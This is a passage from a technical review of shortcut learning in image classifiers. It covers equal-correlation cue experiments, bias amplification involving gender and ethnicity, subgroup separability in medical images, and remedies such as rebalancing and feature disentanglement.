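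Their argument also applies to test images. They removed the textured background from the style-transfer images, as Doshi and colleagues later did, and a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they also shrank the objects to half size, the bias reached 87.7%, but the network then recognised fewer images by either shape or texture.

### What equal correlation leaves uncontrolled

The dispute over pixels is one example of a general problem. Giving every cue the same correlation with the label removes only one of the differences between cues. The experimenter wants to study some of the remaining differences, but others are accidents of how the dataset was built and have to be controlled separately.

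**Class dominance.** Scimeca and colleagues use equal numbers of examples per class, so a network can't favour a cue just because it works on the largest class. But some classes can still be harder to learn than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a bias towards simplicity can harm some groups even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for a model than others. If red squares are much easier than the other classes, they could shape what the network learns first. An experimenter can change which colour goes with which shape between runs and report the preference for each class separately.

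WCST-ML gives every cue the same number of categories, but the categories differ in width. In DSprites, each colour category is a single colour. Orientation has 40 values, which the researchers grouped into three intervals of about equal size, so pictures a few degrees apart can have different labels. Some of the networks' trouble with orientation may come from these boundaries. A fairer comparison would use three well-separated angles, or give each colour category a range of hues that are equally hard to tell apart at the boundaries.

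The number of categories matters most when the label is continuous. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality, with a cue that predicted the human rating. All four cues tested improved the models' ratings while they still predicted the human rating. Reversing the numerical hints lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.878 to −0.011, and reversing an arbitrary A/B identifier also lowered it. An A/B identifier can only split images into two groups, whereas a number can rank them, so the cues may not have carried the same amount of information.

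**Size and contrast.** An experimenter can match the number of pixels in each cue, or swap the cues' sizes as Wolff and Wolff did. When the cues are the colour and shape of the same object, it is easier to change the contrast by fading the colours towards grey until a network learns colour alone as slowly as it learns shape alone. Contrast alone can change which cue a network learns, and the size of this effect depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel that also predicted the label. Ordinary gradient descent concentrated on the digit when the pixel was faint and on the pixel when it was bright. Muon learned both cues at once when the pixel was bright. Results from a single brightness and a single optimiser would have been misleading.

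A network pretrained to recognise objects already favours some cues over others. The basin test supports this, because networks that started very close to a shape solution kept some of their bias towards shape, even on the same data that led randomly initialised networks to rely on colour. Starting from random parameters removes the influence of pretraining but makes the result less relevant to pretrained models. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) studies the two cases separately. Some of its experiments vary how often object and texture match while the network itself is learning. Others freeze a trained network and vary the match only for a small classifier on top, which tests how readily the existing representation supports a shortcut.

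Total brightness in DSprites is an unlabelled cue that depends on colour, scale and shape together. A network that seems to rely on scale may be using total brightness instead. The unbiased accuracies can show that such a cue exists, as they did for face images, where the labelled cues together did not account for the networks' accuracy. To identify the cue, the experimenter has to guess what it is and then vary it. This is easier with generated pictures than with photographs, because the experimenter knows everything that went into a generated picture.

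An experimenter who controlled for size, contrast and variability might find no preference left, as Wolff and Wolff nearly did. The original preference would still be real, because these properties are part of what makes a cue easy to extract. Controlling for them helps identify which ones cause the preference.

### From perfect to partial correlation

Few cues in real data predict the label perfectly, and a network's preference between perfect cues may not hold for imperfect ones. When every cue is perfect, a network can ignore the intended one and still fit the training labels. In Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early dominance, the shortcut's strength is multiplied by its correlation, so at a correlation of 1 the stronger cue wins. The experiment therefore shows which cue is stronger but not by how much, and at weaker correlations the outcome depends on the ratio of their strengths.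 A shortcut 1.1 times as strong as the intended cue loses its early lead when its correlation falls below 0.91, while one ten times as strong keeps its lead until the correlation falls to 0.1.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is

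L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label needed because the rule is imperfect. If two rules are both perfect, D is zero for both, and the simpler one wins however large the dataset. If the simple rule is imperfect, its errors add up, and beyond a certain N the complex rule gives the shorter description.

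Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut (an invented figure). Encoding each label with the shortcut takes −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) extra bits. Dividing 10,000 by this amount gives the number of labels above which the intended rule has the shorter total description.

| Predictivity of the shortcut | Extra bits per label | Examples needed before the intended rule wins |
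|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | about 21,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | about 124,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | about 877,000 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

The last row is the equal-correlation setting. At a predictivity of 1, no amount of data can change a network's preference between cues, but at 0.9 the same preference might disappear with 21,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a version of the coloured digits switched cues in the order their theory predicts. They also point out that more data can do harm, because it can make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning, such as a watermark that identifies where a picture came from.

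*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* includes a small test of imperfect correlation, in which the network began to use the high-level cue as well once false patterns were introduced into the low-level cue. To learn how far a preference survives in realistic data, an experimenter would have to start with data in which every cue predicts the label perfectly, then add exceptions a few at a time, separately for each cue, until the network switches to another cue.

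## Protected attributes as cues

Networks rely on some cues more than others even when all predict the label equally well. In data about people, the cue a network relies on most may be a protected attribute such as ethnicity, and the right remedy then depends on why the network relies on it.

Rebalancing the training data should help if a model relies on ethnicity because ethnicity correlates strongly with the label. But if the model relies on ethnicity because it is easy to extract, the model will still rely more on ethnicity than on the intended cue when the two are equally predictive. The developer would then have to bring the correlation between ethnicity and the label close to zero, which is difficult in real data.

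Even a small remaining correlation can matter. In the linear model described earlier, a cue's contribution after the first step of training is proportional to its correlation times the square of its amplitude. An attribute with a correlation of only 0.1 would start with more influence than an intended cue with a correlation of 0.8 if its amplitude were more than about 2.8 times that of the intended cue. Further training with enough data would correct this in a linear model, but might not in a deep network.

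### Ethnicity, gender and age in face photographs

Scimeca and colleagues repeated their equal-correlation experiment (WCST-ML) on UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 face photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. Each attribute predicted the training label perfectly. UTKFace has only two gender categories, so the researchers used two categories for every attribute, picking two of the five ethnic categories and splitting ages into two intervals of about equal size.

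The researchers trained the same three architectures as before, ten times each. All three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers stopped ethnicity from predicting the label, gender became the dominant cue. The preference for ethnicity was much weaker than the preference for colour in the pictures of simple shapes.

Correlation can't explain this ranking, but the experiment doesn't establish that ethnicity is generally easier to extract than gender. The five ethnic categories were White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others, and some pairs are probably much easier to tell apart than the rest. The result for age similarly depends on the age intervals chosen. People a year apart can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the task is harder than telling 20-year-olds from 70-year-olds.

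Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use skin colour as a cue. They infer this from the networks' preference for colour in the other dataset, and did not test it by, for example, converting the faces to greyscale. Hair, facial structure or lighting could also have contributed.

None of the three attributes alone explained the networks' perfect accuracy on new pictures like those they had trained on. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Alternatively, the networks may have combined the three attributes. A network that took a majority vote among them would classify all such pictures correctly but score only 75% on each attribute when tested on all eight combinations of their values.

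### Balancing men and women

A more thorough form of balancing makes the attribute useless for predicting the label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this with gender in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained networks to name objects in photographs from the COCO dataset and actions in photographs from imSitu. Women appear cooking twice as often as men in imSitu, and earlier researchers had found that a trained model predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men. This exaggeration of a correlation in the training data is called bias amplification.

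Wang and colleagues measured amplification in a network by testing how well a second network, the "attacker", could guess a person's gender. They first gave the attacker the true labels, such as "plate" and "handbag", with enough random errors added to match the first network's accuracy, and then gave it the first network's outputs. If the attacker guessed gender more accurately from the outputs than from the equally inaccurate labels, the difference counted as amplification. The attacker saw equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

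| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

In the balanced versions, men and women appeared about equally often with every label, but amplification stayed almost the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used other things in the photographs that were correlated with gender. For instance, children appear more often with women, and if they also appear often in pictures of cooking, a network may use them as a cue for cooking. Nobody had labelled the children, so the researchers could not balance the data for them. Similarly, making Amazon's hiring tool neutral to particular words could not guarantee that its models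 would not discriminate in some other way.

The paper's title is a fair summary, but the experiment is weaker evidence of reliance on gender than it seems. The attacker received the network's raw scores for every label but received the true labels only as yes or no, and raw scores can carry more information. For example, a slightly raised score for "handbag" might reveal that the person is a woman even when the network correctly answers that there is no handbag. The table therefore shows that the outputs still contained information about gender after balancing, but not that gender changed the answers.

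### Ease of recognising the group

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varied correlation and ease separately, using groups of pictures in place of groups of people. They randomly labeled the classes of an image collection "positive" or "negative", then inverted the colors of some pictures, much like photographic negatives. The inverted and ordinary pictures formed the two groups. They could set the correlation between group and label anywhere from 0 to 1 by choosing how many pictures with each label to invert.

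They measured amplification from the network's final answers. For example, if 80% of the ordinary pictures were positive and the network called 85% of them positive, the amplification would be 5 points. They found no amplification when the correlation was 0. The networks amplified the bias at every intermediate correlation tested, and amplification generally grew with the correlation until the correlation was nearly perfect.

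In another experiment, each image was a blend of two photographs. The first determined the label the network had to predict and the second determined the group, so an image might combine an airplane with a faint bird. Changing the blend made the group easier or harder to see without changing its correlation with the label. When the group was hard to see, the networks' answers were less biased than the data. As the group became more visible than the class, the answers became more biased, and eventually more biased than the data. This happened at all three correlations tested.

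This is good evidence that ease matters as well as correlation, although the blend also makes the class fainter as it makes the group clearer. Even an ideal learner would show part of the effect. Suppose 80% of one group is positive and the class is invisible. The most accurate rule is then to call everyone in that group positive, which raises the positive rate from 80% in the data to 100% in the predictions. Amplification alone therefore doesn't show that training has gone wrong, though it may still be harmful.

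The timing of bias amplification fits the models of training in which networks learn an easy cue first. With a correlation of 0.6 between inversion and label, amplification was greatest early in training and declined as the networks learned to recognise the classes. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that inversion was the label and the objects determined the group, the networks initially reduced the bias.

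Hall and colleagues found no amplification at zero correlation, while Wang and colleagues found substantial amplification in balanced data. The different measures may explain some of this discrepancy. The groups also differ. Hall and colleagues chose at random which pictures to invert, so no other feature of the pictures was correlated with group membership. Men and women in ordinary photographs differ in their clothing, surroundings and the people around them, and balancing the gender labels doesn't remove those correlations.

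### Groups that a network can and cannot see

Medical images vary widely in how easily they reveal which group a patient belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) call this ease "subgroup separability" in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They measured it by training networks to predict age, sex, race or skin type from five image collections, which gave 11 combinations of collection and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays.

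Separability matters when the labels for one group are wrong. The prediction that a network should learn for an image x is

P(disease | x) = Σ P(disease | x, group) × P(group | x),

where the sum runs over the groups. Take an ambiguous image with a true disease probability of 60%, and suppose the training labels miss a quarter of the sick patients in group B but none in group A. If the image shows that the patient is in group B, the network learns a probability of 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% and answers "healthy". If the image does not reveal the group and the groups are equally large, the network learns the average of 60% and 45%, which is 52.5%, and answers "disease" for everyone.

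Jones and colleagues tested this by relabelling 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels. When separability was below an AUC of 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group generally fell further as separability rose, while accuracy for the other group was mostly unaffected.

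The correlation that caused this harm was small overall. If 20% of each group had the disease (an invented figure), the relabelling would lower the recorded rate in one group to 15% and produce a correlation of about 0.07 between group and label. Among patients who have the disease, the correlation would be about 0.38. A developer who checked only the overall correlation might not think it worth correcting.

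The evidence that separability caused the difference is weaker. All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are images of skin or retinas, so the type of image changed along with separability. A better test would use the same X-rays and vary how much the group is hidden in them. The formula still gives a good reason to expect the effect.

When a network cannot distinguish the groups, mislabelling one group in the training data can lower performance for all of them by similar amounts. An audit that compares the groups' error rates will then fail to detect the unfair labelling.

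### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

A network encodes an attribute if someone can recover the attribute from the network's internal responses, whether or not its answers depend on the attribute. Researchers usually test for encoding by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from a trained network's responses.

*ShortKit-ML* (2026) cites earlier work showing that probes can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's responses, and that directions associated with bias may persist after attempts to remove them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a leading chest X-ray model encoded much more demographic information than radiologists did. The model also had larger performance gaps between groups, and missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. The encoding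 may have caused these gaps, but the two could also occur together without one causing the other.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether networks that encode more information about a patient's age also have error rates that vary more with age. They trained networks to find effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. They strengthened, weakened or reversed the training signal from this output to make the networks encode age more or less. In all, they trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings.

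To see whether the test worked, they changed the correlation between age and effusion by dropping some patients from the training data.

| Training data | Mean age gap, patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation, age encoding and unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |

As the correlation between age and effusion increased, the fairness of the networks depended more on how well they encoded age. The X-rays came from the same collection throughout, so age stayed about equally easy to extract. The result is therefore also evidence that stronger correlation increases the harmful use of an attribute even when it is no easier to extract.

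How well a network encoded a patient's age revealed very little about how much harmful use it made of that information. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with probes predicting it to an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in networks trained on balanced data, and by about 47% in those trained on biased data.

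They also applied the test to race. Among networks trained to detect an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal error rates for Black and White patients (a rank correlation of 0.47). Some of the networks that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The result for acne was different. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the networks encoded age strongly, and their performance varied with age, in some cases by roughly half or more per decade. But networks that encoded age more strongly were not significantly more unfair (rank correlation 0.18). Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the unfairness, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that there were too few older patients.

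That conclusion is plausible but slightly overstated. The 0.18 for acne is close to the 0.22 counted as shortcut learning in the original X-rays, and the two values fall on opposite sides of a conventional significance threshold. It is safer to conclude that a large age gap in the data did not produce a large shortcut effect.

### An order of tests

These results suggest an order for investigating a model that may be using a protected attribute.

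1. Measure the attribute's correlation with the label in the training data, overall and among patients or applicants who are alike in other relevant ways. Check related cues as well, such as the hospital or the background, as far as the records allow.
2. Measure how easily the same kind of network can extract the attribute. Train one copy to predict the attribute and another to predict the intended cue, with the same number of examples, and compare their accuracy and how quickly they learn.
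3. Vary one factor at a time. Resample the data to give several levels of correlation, keeping the number of examples and the share of each label fixed. Then restore the original correlation and make the attribute harder to see, for instance by removing colour.
4. Measure how far each of the resulting models relies on the attribute, using a cue-conflict test. Compare error rates between groups too, since a model can be unfair without relying on the attribute.

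The first two measurements can't replace the fourth. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a shortcut was detectable with an age gap of 3.1 years but not with one of 18.6 years. Probing the final model is useful for finding candidates, but a successful probe doesn't establish that the model relies on the attribute, which should be tested separately.

Hall and colleagues point out that the second step requires building a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, which many developers would prefer not to have. Brown and colleagues recommend removing the age or race output before anyone uses the diagnostic model, so that nobody can misuse it.

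The answers may also change when the model moves to another hospital, with different patients and scanners. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines models' use of demographic information both on data like the training data and on external test sets. It covers radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, and uses six chest X-ray collections from around the world.

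### Remedies for each cause

A developer can rebalance the data by repeating rare combinations of attribute and label, or dropping some of the common ones, until the attribute no longer predicts the label. Reweighting does the same by counting errors on rare combinations more heavily. If attribute and label match in 95% of examples, each exception needs 19 times the weight of an ordinary example. Neither method can work if there are no exceptions, and if there are only a few, a large network may memorise them.

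Other remedies try to make the attribute harder to extract from the network's representation, meaning its internal responses. Wang and colleagues used adversarial training: they trained a second network to predict gender from the first network's responses, and trained the first to make those predictions fail. On the original COCO data, this lowered amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, while F1, a measure of accuracy on the main task, fell only from 53.8 to 52.5. Blacking out faces lowered amplification only to 9.3 points, so most of the information about gender must also have been available elsewhere in the picture.

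Adding adversarial training to balanced data gave the lowest amplification, 2.5 points, but F1 was only 39.0, largely because balancing had reduced the training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156. Altering the training images is a simpler way to make protected attributes harder to detect. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that this worked for race and other attributes in medical images and improved fairness.

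Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared both kinds of remedy. They used handwritten digits with thick or thin lines, chest X-rays from men and women, and retinal scans with or without an artificial filter. The unwanted cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, a correlation of 0.9, but only 5% of the time in the hardest test.

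Their representation methods split the internal responses into one part for the diagnosis and another for the unwanted cue, then penalised any statistical dependence between the two. The measures of dependence included mutual information and distance correlation, which detects curved as well as straight-line relationships. The table gives the AUC on the hardest test.

| Remedy | Digits (line thickness) | X-rays (sex) | Retinal scans (filter) |
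|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a change to the representation. The results on retinal scans support this, but when sex was the unwanted cue, the combination improved on rebalancing alone by only 0.01, far less than the variation between runs. Sex is the only protected attribute in the benchmark, so the case for combining the remedies to protect people is weaker than the overall conclusion suggests.

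The penalty on distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays without rebalancing. This is probably because sex and effusion match in 95% of the training images, so accurate predictions of the two must also depend on each other, and the penalty works against accuracy. Rebalancing makes the two labels independent, so the network can predict both accurately and keep the penalty low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty on mutual information worked without rebalancing, although training with it took 52 minutes, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

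The benchmark also measures encoding separately from reliance. After rebalancing alone, a probe could still recover line thickness with 84% accuracy from the part of the network meant for digits, slightly above the 80% without any remedy. But rebalancing raised the AUC on the hardest test from 0.88 to 0.97. Adding distance correlation reduced the probe's accuracy to 52%, about chance, and raised the AUC by only another 0.01. Removing the encoding may therefore not be worth much extra effort for a developer concerned only with reliance. It matters more if someone might later use the representation for another purpose.

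How much the remedies helped also depended on the strength of the correlation. For digits, they made little difference until line thickness matched the label in more than 85% of training examples. At 95%, most of them raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10, and at 98% the best raised it by 0.25 to 0.30. For the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% to 93%. For the X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. The level at which a correlation becomes harmful thus seems to differ between cues, so it would make little sense to set one acceptable level for all attributes.

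### When the attribute carries real information

All these remedies can discard useful information when they remove a correlation. Breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with light skin, so a model that does not use sex or skin color may diagnose these diseases less accurately.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this objection for methods that remove an attribute from the representation. Suppose an image contains separate features of the disease and the attribute. Ordinary training will use the attribute only if it helps to predict the label once the disease features are known. If it doesn't help, there is nothing to remove. If it does, it will also help on test data from the same distribution, so removing it discards useful information. In their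 experiments on the 11 combinations from the 2023 study, removal never clearly improved accuracy on such data.

An i.i.d. test set contains the same bias as the training data. If doctors have underdiagnosed one group, the test labels will also be wrong for that group, and a model that corrects the mistake will score lower. The proof does not cover a test set without this bias.

Whether the attribute's information is legitimate depends on where the correlation comes from. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe three sources, with a medical example of each:

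- The disease looks different in the images, because clinics in different places refer patients for scans at different stages.
- The disease is more common in one group, because that group has had worse access to healthcare.
- The labels differ in quality, because software extracted them from reports written in different languages.

Jones and Glocker argue that an expert must judge which of these pathways are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on data without the unfair pathways, even if nobody can collect such data. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because two causal explanations can fit the same dataset and require opposite corrections.

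Even when the bias is unfair and absent from the test data, removing the attribute may not help. Jones and colleagues introduced each kind of bias into the training data and tested on the unaltered data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the disease looked different in that group and the attribute was easy to extract, and therefore easy for the network to exploit. It brought little benefit for the other two kinds of bias. When the attribute was hard to extract, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because removing the attribute also removed signs of the disease.

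An attribute that is informative on average can also lead to harm in unusual cases. If a disease were 100 times as common in women as in men (an invented figure), the ideal learner would need a likelihood ratio about 100 times as high to diagnose it in a man. That policy gives the fewest errors overall, but it misses a larger share of the cases in men than in women. Brown and colleagues suggest comparing models that encode the attribute to different degrees, so that clinicians can see how much less accurate a fairer model would be before choosing one.
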